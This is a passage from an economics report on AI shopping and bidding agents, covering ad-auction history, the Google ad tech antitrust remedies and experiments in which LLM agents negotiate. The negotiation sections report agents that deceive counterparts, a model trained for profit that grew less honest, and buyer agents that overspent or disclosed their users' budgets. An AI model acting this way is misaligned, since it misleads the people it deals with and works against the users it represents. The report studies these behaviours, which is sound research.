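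Whether the agents' purchases would then trigger more purchases depends on their instructions. Suppose a shop's software raises the price of a coffee machine by 5% after every 100 sales, starting at 75. Agents that look elsewhere when a price rises would soon end the increases. But shoppers might tell their agents to buy as soon as the price starts rising, for fear of paying more later. If nobody's budget exceeds 100, each batch of purchases would then trigger the next until the sixth increase took the price past 100, with the last buyers paying about 96. A reservation price thus limits how far the price can climb. Financial traders often lack this limit because they buy to resell, and agents buying concert tickets for resale would lack it too.

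Human confirmation, which Muse requires, slows the loop further. Few people would approve $23 million for a book about flies, but someone who had not seen the morning's price might well approve 96 for a coffee machine. Confirmation also protects users less if they tire of the requests and give their agents standing permission, as investors do with a stop-loss order.

Consumers can return most goods bought online, so a bad purchase usually costs them less than a bad trade costs an investor. A seller's losses are limited by its stock. A shop that bought 100 coffee machines for 60 each can lose at most about 6,000 by selling them for a penny, whereas Knight had no comparable limit on its losses. A shop can also cancel orders before it ships them. Richard Lloyd, then head of the consumer group Which?, told Channel 4 News that retailers usually need not honour an obvious pricing mistake. But the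 stock limit does little to help a small business that loses its whole stock, and faster dispatch leaves less time to cancel.

The buyer's consent does not protect the seller in such a case. People placed the penny orders in 2014 themselves and were happy to confirm them. Agents that check prices all day could find the next pricing mistake within minutes and alert thousands of users, so a small shop might sell out before its owner saw the first order.

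## Advertising auctions, bidding software and conflicted intermediaries

Buyers and sellers of online advertising have both used software for more than twenty years. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's software offers the empty ad space to one or more exchanges, which request bids from programs acting for advertisers. Bids arrive in about a tenth of a second, and the winner's ad loads with the page. For search ads, advertisers set bids in advance on words such as "coffee machine", and the search engine ranks the ads whenever someone types those words. The advertiser is the buyer in these auctions, so its bidding software is comparable to a shopper's agent.

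### Bids that climbed and collapsed

Overture, which Yahoo later bought, built the first large market in search ads in the late 1990s. Each advertiser paid its own bid for every click, an arrangement called a first-price auction. Advertisers could see one another's bids and change their own at any time.

For example, two advertisers might compete for two positions on a page. The top position brings 100 clicks an hour and the lower one 50, and the minimum bid is 10 cents. A click is worth $1.00 to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B. If B bids 10 cents, A can take the top position for 11. B then bids 12, A bids 13, and they keep outbidding each other by a cent.

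When A reaches 45 cents, B would have to pay 46 for the top position and would make $34 an hour there. It would make $35 in the lower position at the minimum price, so it drops its bid to 10 cents. A no longer needs to pay 45, so it cuts its bid to 11, and the climb starts again. Each cycle takes 36 bids.

The economists Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found this pattern in Overture's records from 2002 and 2003. Bids rose in small steps and then fell sharply, forming a sawtooth on a chart. Few people would change a bid by a cent every few minutes by hand, so advertisers used software. Whoever reacted fastest spent more time in the top position at a low price, which gave everyone a reason to buy faster software. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that Overture lost revenue because of this bidding.

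### A rule that made speed less useful

Google adopted a different rule for search ads in 2002, the generalised second-price auction, and Overture later followed. Each advertiser pays only what it needs to keep its position, which in the simplest case is the bid of the advertiser below. Google also gives extra weight to ads that people are more likely to click. If A bids 90 cents and B bids 45, A pays 45. A gains nothing by lowering its bid to 46, and B would lose money by paying 90 cents for the top position, so neither has a reason to keep changing its bid.

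Advertisers still had to think about their rivals when bidding. Bidding what a click is worth works well in a second-price auction for a single item, where a bid decides only whether the bidder wins. With several positions, a bid also decides which one the bidder gets, and a lower position may be more profitable. If A and B both bid their full values, A pays 80 cents a click and makes $20 an hour. By bidding 79 cents instead, A would take the lower position at the 10-cent minimum and make $45. Edelman and Ostrovsky found signs of strategic bidding on both Google and Yahoo after the change.

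Many combinations of bids are stable under this rule. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz argued in 2007 for the one in which B bids 45 cents, the price at which it would do equally well in either position. The search engine then earns $50 an hour, compared with an average of about $42 over the sawtooth cycle. The advertisers together keep $90, compared with $94 before, out of which they had to pay for their bidding software. The new rule ended most of the wasteful rebidding, but in this example the search engine gets most of the benefit.

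### When the buyers' agents won

The second-price rule had a weakness that advertisers' agents could exploit. B's bid sets A's price, and B loses nothing by lowering it as long as B keeps the second position. Separate companies have no reason to do each other this favour, but an agency that bids for both of them does:

| Hourly result | Search engine earns | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, average over a cycle | $42 | $55 | $39 |
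| Second-price auction, separate bidders | $50 | $55 | $35 |
| Second-price auction, one agency for both | $15 | $90 | $35 |
| The same, with the minimum bid raised to 45 cents | $67.50 | $55 | $17.50 |

The agency bids 10 cents for B, and A's bill falls from $45 an hour to $10. An advertiser outside the agency would limit the saving, because B would have to outbid it to stay in second place.

In a 2021 *American Economic Review* study, Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti tested whether this happens. Many big advertisers had by then handed their bidding to a few agency networks. Decarolis and Rovigatti had data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions and worked out which agency each advertiser used. They used machine learning to group keywords into markets, such as particular kinds of insurance or charity, and measured how concentrated the agencies were in each.

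Decarolis and Rovigatti used mergers between agencies to estimate how concentration affects Google's revenue, because simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets could mislead if agencies cluster where prices were already changing. When one large agency buys another, a single company ends up representing both sets of clients in hundreds of small markets, usually for reasons unrelated to any one of those markets. The average increase in concentration from these mergers cut Google's revenue by about 11%.

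In one reported case, two charities that collect donated goods, Habitat for Humanity and the Salvation Army, had been bidding on the same search terms before a merger brought them under one agency network.

A merged agency also has more data and may simply bid better, so the result doesn't prove that agencies deliberately held their clients' bids down. A later study by Francesco Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis, Antonio Penta and Ksenia Shakhgildyan looked for coordination directly, using a search engine's own records. They detected it in 55% of the observed cases where one agency bid for competing advertisers, and estimated that it cost the search engine at most 5.3–10.4% of revenue. Earlier theoretical work by Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta showed that the second-price rule for search ads is more vulnerable to such agencies than the rule Facebook used, which charges each advertiser for the harm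 its presence does to the others.

Advertisers did not necessarily gain what Google lost. Decarolis and Rovigatti measured Google's revenue, and an agency can keep part of a saving through its fees. Agencies have also had conflicts of interest. In 2016 investigators hired by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, reported that agencies widely took undisclosed rebates from the media companies they bought from. Google can also respond by raising the minimum bid, as in the last row of the table. In that case the search engine does better than before the agency arrived, at the expense of B, who never gained from the coordination.

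### Trusting the auctioneer

Second-price auctions also make it easier for a dishonest auctioneer to overcharge the winner. A winner who bid 90 cents and is billed 45 can't easily check that somebody else bid 45, so the auctioneer could invent a bid of 89 and charge that instead. In a first-price auction the winner knows it should pay its own bid. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li have shown formally that this makes the auctioneer's promise to follow the rules easier to believe.

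Exchanges for display ads, the kind that appear on news sites, had mostly returned to first-price auctions by 2019. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated simple learning programs that bid against each other repeatedly. Without any instruction to cooperate, the programs settled on bids well below what the ads were worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. The low bids became less common when the auctioneer told losing programs the bid they would have needed to win. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions. An auction's operator can therefore influence prices through the information it discloses as well as through the rules for what bidders pay.

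### One company on every side

Google had further influence because it worked for both the buyers and the sellers. Publishers used its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), to decide which ad to show. Many advertisers bought through AdWords, now called Google Ads. Google's exchange, AdX, connected the two. One Google employee compared the arrangement to a bank owning the New York Stock Exchange, in a message that the Justice Department later quoted in its case against the company.

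In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two of these markets, publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. DFP had 91% of the ad server market, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. Brinkema also found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together, according to *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong 2025). Publishers wanted AdX's real-time bids because AdX was the way to reach AdWords' advertisers, and they had to use DFP to get those bids.

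Google used this position to write auction rules in its own favour. Montoya (2026) names three in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. One, First Look, let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid. If a rival had paid an average of $1.50 for similar spaces, AdX could win by bidding slightly more than that, even if the rival would have paid $3 for this one.

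Publishers bypassed First Look with software that collected bids from several exchanges before contacting Google. Under Last Look, AdX then received the best of those bids before running its own auction. If a rival offered $2.00 and a buyer on AdX was willing to pay $3.00, AdX could win for $2.01. Rivals won only the ad spaces for which no buyer on AdX would pay at least a cent more.

Google ended Last Look in 2019 and introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other exchanges. Some publishers had set higher minimums for Google to offset its advantages and keep rival exchanges in business.

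Publishers lost a good deal of money, as well as control over their prices. AdX kept 20% of each sale and, as Lima-Strong reports, did not lower its share even when other exchanges cut theirs. On an ad that sold for $5, the publisher received $4. If competition had halved the fee, publishers and advertisers would have had another 50 cents to divide.

It is less clear how much advertisers lost. Brinkema rejected the claim that Google had monopolized the networks through which advertisers buy, because the government had not shown that these formed a separate market. Last Look may have let some of Google's advertisers buy space for less, at the publisher's expense. An intermediary that works for both sides may not always favour the same one. Google could treat publishers worse because they had few alternatives.

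### What the court ordered

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Brinkema refused both requests on 2 September 2026 and gave the two sides 30 days to draft a final judgment.

She ordered changes to Google's conduct instead. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software many publishers use to collect bids, and AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers. Google also agreed to explain how its auctions work and promised that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding. The AdWords promise was a large concession, because Google's proposed judgment of September 2025, published by the Department of Justice (2025), would have left out its buying tools.

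The Department of Justice had argued in its brief that such rules would not be enough, because the court would be "requiring Google to act contrary to its economic incentives" and would have to supervise the company indefinitely. A separate owner of AdX would have no reason to favour Google's other products. Brinkema thought a break-up too complex and disruptive, and noted that the government had not found a buyer. Montoya reports that she also thought AI might unsettle the market for display ads on its own.

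Montoya criticizes the decision. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted, and its requirements to share data and work with rivals do not cover DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. Brinkema also rejected most of the proposed protections against retaliation. The European Commission agrees with the government on the main point. It has said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

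Google said in 2025 that it would appeal against the finding that it broke the law. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing against the refusal to break up the company.

According to Montoya, Google may not steer AdWords' bids to its own exchange and ad server unless advertisers' instructions to meet a target return call for it. This exception could be wide, because many advertisers now give Google a target and leave the bidding to its software.

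### Giving the platform a goal

In autobidding, an advertiser states a budget and a goal, such as getting the most sales possible at an average advertising cost of $20 each. The platform's software estimates how likely each viewer is to buy and sets a bid for each auction. Google has said that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. It appeals to advertisers because Google knows far more about each viewer than they do and no person could set millions of bids a day.

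But the software can meet the advertiser's goal and still spend too much. Say a shop makes $25 on each coffee machine before advertising, and its goal is to spend an average of no more than $20 on ads per sale. Ads could bring it ten sales at $10 each and ten more at $30 each. All twenty together cost $400, an average of $20, so the software buys them all. The shop makes $100. With only the first ten it would have made $150, because each of the others loses $5. The platform collects $400 instead of $100.

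A careful shop could avoid this by setting a limit of $25 on every sale rather than a target for the average. Aranyak Mehta and Andrés Perlroth, both researchers at Google, explain why it might prefer a target. Setting a limit reveals the most the shop will pay for a sale, and a platform that is free to change the rules can then raise the minimum bid until the shop keeps almost nothing. If the shop reveals only a target of $20, it keeps $5 a sale on average however high the minimum goes, because the software stops buying when the average passes $20. In their model, an advertiser who doubts that the platform will keep to its announced rules earns more by setting a target, and under some conditions the platform does too.

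Mehta and Perlroth also studied, with Yeganeh Alimohammadi, whether advertisers should tell the software their true goals. They found that an advertiser can sometimes gain by misstating its budget or target, in both first-price and second-price auctions. An advertiser that hands over its bidding therefore still needs a strategy for what to tell the software.

These are models, and there is little public evidence on how platforms' bidding software treats advertisers in practice. The evidence that Google can raise prices without advertisers noticing is better. In a separate case about its search business, Google executive Jerry Dischler testified in 2023 that the company had changed its auctions in ways that raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser, and perhaps 10% for some searches, and that it tended not to tell advertisers. An advertiser that sets only a goal would see such an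 increase as slightly fewer sales for the same money, which could have many other causes.

The platform usually also counts the sales. Experiments at eBay by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis showed how misleading such counts can be. eBay was paying for ads on searches that included its own name, and when it stopped, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary, unpaid results. Software set to find cheap sales would have rated those ads highly, and so would eBay if it had relied on the usual reports.

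### How much of this applies to shoppers

The agencies' success suggests that an agent with many users can get them better prices, but in most shops it would need a different method. The agencies saved money by stopping their clients from bidding against each other. Two Muse users who want the same coffee machine are not bidding against each other, because the shop has plenty. Muse could instead get better prices by sending 50,000 buyers to whichever manufacturer made the best offer. Concert tickets sold at auction are closer to the advertising case. An agent acting for 1,000 fans could hold down the price of 500 tickets, but it would have to decide which fans got them.

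Retailers' own agents, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, are more like AdWords, because the same company runs both the agent and the marketplace where it buys. This need not harm shoppers. AdWords gave small businesses access to advertising they could hardly have bought otherwise, and a retailer that wants customers to return has reason to recommend products they will like. The conflict of interest becomes a problem when customers cannot easily leave or cannot tell that they would do better elsewhere.

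Advertisers are much better placed than shoppers to find out whether an intermediary is serving them well. They buy the same thing millions of times and can turn their ads off in some cities and not in others, as eBay did. They can also hire auditors, though auditors can't always trace all the money. In 2020 the accounting firm PwC tried to trace the spending of 15 large advertisers in Britain. About half the money reached publishers, and PwC could not trace another 15%. In a second study, published in 2023, the untraceable share was down to 3%.

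Someone who buys a coffee machine every ten years makes too few purchases to run an experiment on her agent. The agent's provider sees millions of purchases, so it could compare what users pay when the agent searches more widely or ignores sellers' fees, but it has less reason to publish the results. Google, for example, agreed to explain how its advertising auctions work only after it had lost an antitrust case.

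## Experiments in which AI agents trade with each other

Researchers can compare the deals that different AI agents get by having them negotiate over the same item, a comparison that shoppers cannot easily make themselves. Since at least 2023, researchers have had language models bargain with each other, mostly as simulated buyers and sellers but in two cases over people's own belongings.

### Unequal agents haggling over list prices

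Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected the details of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and used 50 of them in negotiations between an AI buyer and an AI seller. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated. The buyer made the first offer, and the two could then talk for up to 30 rounds. Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against every model, including itself. Each pair negotiated over each product with five buyer budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

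Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the rate at which these agents blundered is a poor guide to Muse or Dots. The comparison between unequal agents has aged better. Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen as weak ones:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
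|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0–5.1% | 1.1–2.1% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3–17.4% | 6.9–14.1% lower |

Using a weak agent cost both buyers and sellers money, but it cost sellers much more. When GPT-3.5 was the seller's agent, the best and worst buyers' agents got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, whereas the choice of seller's agent changed the discount by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer's agent.

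This is probably because the talks started from a retail price both sides knew, and the price fell only when the seller agreed to lower it. The buyer's skill therefore affected the price only within the range the seller's agent allowed. A strong seller gave every buyer a small discount, so even a strong buyer could get only about 6% off, while a weak seller gave large discounts even to weak buyers.

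If these percentages held for a coffee machine priced at 75, a buyer facing a strong seller would save at most about 1.50 by replacing a weak agent with a strong one. Taking the strong agent to a shop with a weak seller would save between 5 and 11. An agent good at finding weak sellers might therefore be worth more than one good at haggling. The experiment could not test this, because each buyer had only one seller.

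The seller's losses are also worse than they look, because the percentages are of the price, not the profit. A shop that pays 60 for the machine and sells it for 67.50 instead of 75 cuts its price by 10% and its profit by half.

These figures come from just 39 deals that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property dominates the price comparison. A $5 million house counts as much as 5,000 laptops at $1,000 each. The average discounts rank the pairings in the same order, which somewhat supports the ranking, but neither measure shows how well agents bargain over ordinary household goods.

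A seller's total profit depended on how many deals it closed as well as its margin on each. GPT-4o-mini had the best margins but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did reasonably well on both, and its total profit as a seller was 13 times GPT-3.5's. In a separate test of six Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones bought at lower prices and sold at higher ones.

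### Budgets that agents overspent or gave away

Some buyers' agents agreed to prices above their users' budgets. GPT-3.5 went over budget in about 6% of cases and the smaller Qwen model in about 12%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users with the least to spend were most at risk. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest negotiator of the nine models, but it overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost.

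Generous budgets also led some buyers' agents to overpay. Zhu and colleagues had told the agents not to reveal their budgets unless they had to, but many did when the seller asked. The seller then made offers close to the budget, even if it was above the retail price, and some agents accepted. The DeepSeek models and the newest OpenAI models in the test did not overpay in this way.

The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents stop bargaining once an offer is affordable. This probably explains part of the gap, but tight budgets also raise the average discount by ruling out small ones. A buyer whose budget is 20% below the retail price needs a discount of at least 20% to stay within it.

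A user could try to exploit this by understating her budget. If the coffee machine is worth 100 to her and she tells her agent to spend no more than 80, it may bargain harder. But it will also walk away from a seller whose lowest price is 85, and she will lose a purchase that would have left her 15 better off. Some weak agents in the experiment didn't walk away after the seller had named its final price, but kept asking for a lower one until the 30 rounds ran out.

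### A market in employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how unequal agents trade real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with anyone.

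Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four. In the real market, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants brought in the items and exchanged them.

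The same people offered the same goods in every market, so Anthropic could compare what each item sold for. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Among items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05.

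The two effects almost cancel. Suppose both sides start with Haiku. If the seller switches to Opus, the price rises by $2.68, and if the buyer then switches too, it falls by $2.45, ending 23 cents higher than it began. As in the coffee-machine table, each side has a good reason to upgrade even though the two upgrades together barely change the price, but here the numbers are measured rather than assumed. The calculation relies on Anthropic's assumption that the effects of the two agents can be added together.

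Whether such upgrades are wasteful depends on what else the better model does for its price. Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. If those trades would otherwise never have happened, Opus increased the total gains from trade. If Opus agents reached buyers before Haiku agents did, they took deals that colleagues would otherwise have made. Comparing Opus users with Haiku users in the same market cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

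Bargaining also may not account for all of the price gap. The agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic cautions that its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at spotting promising opportunities. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these raw averages are even less reliable because they cover different goods.

Buyers' agents mattered about as much as sellers' agents here, unlike in the 2025 simulation. This may be because a used bike has no official retail price for the seller to insist on, and a buyer whose offer fails can spend the money on another seller's goods.

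### People who did not notice

Participants with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed the disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could have been due to chance. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the markets by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

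This evidence is weaker than the price evidence. A split of 17 to 11 could easily happen by chance, but it is also what one would expect if about 60% of people preferred the result they got with Opus. Detecting a preference of that size reliably would take roughly 160 people. An average near 4 on the fairness scale can also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

It would also have been hard for anyone to notice. The typical item cost $12, and many items, such as a cardboard jack-o'-lantern, have no obvious price. Someone who buys a coffee machine and later sees it for less in another shop can more easily tell that she overpaid. But for goods without an obvious price, the experiment undermines the argument that competition will keep agents good because dissatisfied shoppers will switch. Participants could compare all four results, which real shoppers can't do, and many still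 preferred the one from the weaker agent.

They may have been right to. A person selling old books and hoping for a snowboard probably cares more about getting the snowboard than about $2.50. Over several trades, one well-chosen item can outweigh a small loss on every price.

### Instructions and missing information

Some participants asked for tough negotiators. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to be thought of as nice. Tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether goods sold or on what buyers paid. Goods sold for about $6 more when their owners had asked for tough selling, but most of that gap was explained by those owners setting asking prices about $26 higher.

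The participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be tough may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, avoided this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor for a book their person would enjoy. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions itself. The choice of model again made more difference to how well agents negotiated than the instructions did.

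Project Swap also measured how well agents knew participants' preferences, which prices don't show. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether the agent would have ranked them in the same order. The agents ordered 61% of pairs of books correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, but the agents still got almost four in ten pairs wrong.

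The agents traded well given what they knew, but the market fell short of its potential, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The same problem had arisen in Project Deal, when an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

For everyday shopping, this suggests that a provider could often do more for its users by learning what they want than by improving how its agent negotiates. An agent with access to someone's email and past orders would know far more than these agents did. Those records would also reveal to a seller how much the person is willing to pay, so the agent would have more to keep secret.

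### When the company behind the model matters more

Every agent in Anthropic's two markets was a version of Claude. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with each other 9,840 times over a supply contract. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was.

More capable models were much less likely to accept contracts that lost money for one side. The least capable group did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in none. The most capable models also captured more of the available gain.

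How the buyer and seller split that gain depended more on which company had made the model. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. For the coffee machine, where the gain was 40, those shares would mean prices of 84, 80 and 72. All the models had the same instructions, so the difference comes from their training.

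Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better. When buying from GPT-5.2, another GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gain, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Across companies, capability was a poor predictor of a model's share. Qwen's best model was highly capable but got only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. Google's best model got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

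A ranking of agents from best to worst would be of limited use to a shopper, because the best agent for her depends partly on which model the shop uses. She usually doesn't know that, and an update on either side could change which agent is best. A large retailer, however, can test its software against each of the main consumer agents.

Both sides can also adjust how their agents bargain. In this experiment, the agents' instructions included how much of its value a deal would lose with each round of delay. These patience figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce, which fits the central role of patience in bargaining theory. Owners can give their agents figures that don't match their real situations. For example, someone whose coffee machine broke this morning could tell her agent to bargain as though she could wait a month for a new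 one.

The trick would probably work less well in a shop. The instructions told each agent how patient the other side was, but a real seller has no reason to believe a buyer who says she can wait. The best setting also depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so the highest number would not always be the best choice.

Instructions mattered a lot here but little in Anthropic's markets. An order to be tough mostly changes an agent's manner, while a figure for the cost of waiting changes which offers it should accept. The people writing the instructions may also matter. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition to write instructions for negotiating agents, with 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals, while dominant agents were particularly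 good at claiming a large share. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people instructing it, and the differences between people carried over into their agents' results.

Competitors who write and refine instructions are more likely to find ones that work than employees who give a ten-minute interview. If so, skill at instructing agents also creates a capability gap, because retailers can hire people who have it, while most shoppers will type a sentence or two and rely on their provider's instructions.

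### Agents that gained from knowing less

In bargaining theory, the side with better information generally gets the better deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the reverse with AI agents. In the experiment, a buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each round, both named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If six rounds passed without a deal, neither got anything.

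Each agent knew its own reservation price. In some negotiations one agent also knew the other's, while the other had only a range of possibilities. Five models played against themselves, and the table gives the share of the available gain that went to the side that knew less:

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both prices | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both prices |
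|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain this result. A buyer who doesn't know that the coffee machine cost the seller 60 might start by offering 50. The seller can't accept, but the bargaining now starts from a low price. A buyer who knows about the 60 has less reason to make an offer the seller will have to reject, so it might start at 65. In about two thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and then conceded more.

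The informed agents did try to mislead. Another AI model rated their honesty at a little over 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were mildly inclined to believe them. But the informed agents conceded so much that they gained no advantage from their dishonesty.

This seems like good news for a shopper whose agent has revealed what she is willing to pay, but sellers in the 2025 simulation did profit from learning a buyer's budget. Those buyers were mostly older models, and many had budgets above the retail price, so an inflated offer could still seem acceptable. The result also doesn't apply to a shop that sets a personal price for each customer and refuses to haggle.

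The advantage of knowing less might also disappear with training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible from these negotiations. It became better at bargaining and less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, both bargained aggressively and the seller got more of the gain. The total gain was smaller than before training.

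This is closer to an arms race than anything in Anthropic's markets. Both sides improved at the task their trainers had set, but together they had less to share. The experiment shows that good results with untrained agents may not last once companies start training theirs for profit, though it used only one small model and does not establish that larger agents would behave the same way.

### Sellers with little to lose

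None of these experiments set a real company against real customers. The sellers in Project Deal were selling things they no longer wanted, and some cared more about being pleasant to colleagues than about the price. In the simulations, researchers wrote the seller's instructions and did not let it revise them based on earlier sales. A retailer could test ten opening offers on 10,000 shoppers' agents in the morning and use the most profitable one by the afternoon. It could also learn which phrases make a particular agent concede. The price gaps measured so far may therefore understate what a determined seller could achieve.

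The designs also left out some of the shopper's advantages. Most of the simulations tied each buyer to a single seller, whereas a consumer's agent can compare dozens of shops and walk away from all of them. The car-rental simulation described earlier let several firms compete and change their contracts, but its customers were language models too. Because the agents in these experiments could nearly always make a counter-offer, the results apply most directly to second-hand goods, cars, homes and business contracts, and less to shops that never haggle.

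Companies are better placed than academics to collect the missing evidence. Walmart, for example, already uses software from a firm called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, so it could compare the terms that suppliers get with and without an agent of their own. An agent provider could also give randomly chosen users a weaker model and record whether they notice.

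## Experiments in which sellers adapt to AI shoppers

A shop that refuses to haggle can still adapt to its customers' agents by rewriting its listings, answering enquiries faster than its rivals, restating its fees or changing its prices. Researchers have tested each of these, mostly one at a time and in simulated markets.

### Position and labels

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed AI agents eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how much each of these affected what the agents bought. They told the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick a good product for a typical person.

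All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the far left, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still sell as much to agents running on Claude or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only 17% for agents running on Gemini.

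The shop's own endorsement, an "Overall Pick" label, also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Advertising could still be profitable, because a place in the top row gains more sales than the label loses.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias, which persisted when they received a ranked list of data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

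Newer models still favour certain positions, but mainly when there is little else to distinguish the options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between software tools. When two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 percentage points higher, except with Claude, which favoured the second. This bias did not harm the user, since the tools were the same. In a later experiment with ten tools whose descriptions differed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the first one at rates mostly between 8% and 25%, compared with 10% by chance. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, treats resistance to order effects as a precondition for measuring a model's other preferences.

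### Rewriting the listing

Allouah and colleagues also let one seller respond once. They gave an AI model a product's listing and the sales shares of all eight products, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of cases the rewrite made no detectable difference, but a phone cover gained almost 24 points. If all eight sellers had rewritten their listings, their gains and losses in share would have cancelled out.

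*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much extra a shopper could pay because of a product's wording, which a gain in share at equal prices does not reveal. The study offered an agent two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. GPT-4o favoured a coffee machine described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers until it cost 15% more than the other. On a machine priced at 75, the sentence would be worth about 11 to the seller. A neutral factual sentence about headphones won nearly every choice at equal prices, but a 2% higher price was enough to offset it.

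The models differed widely in how much more they would pay for headphones:

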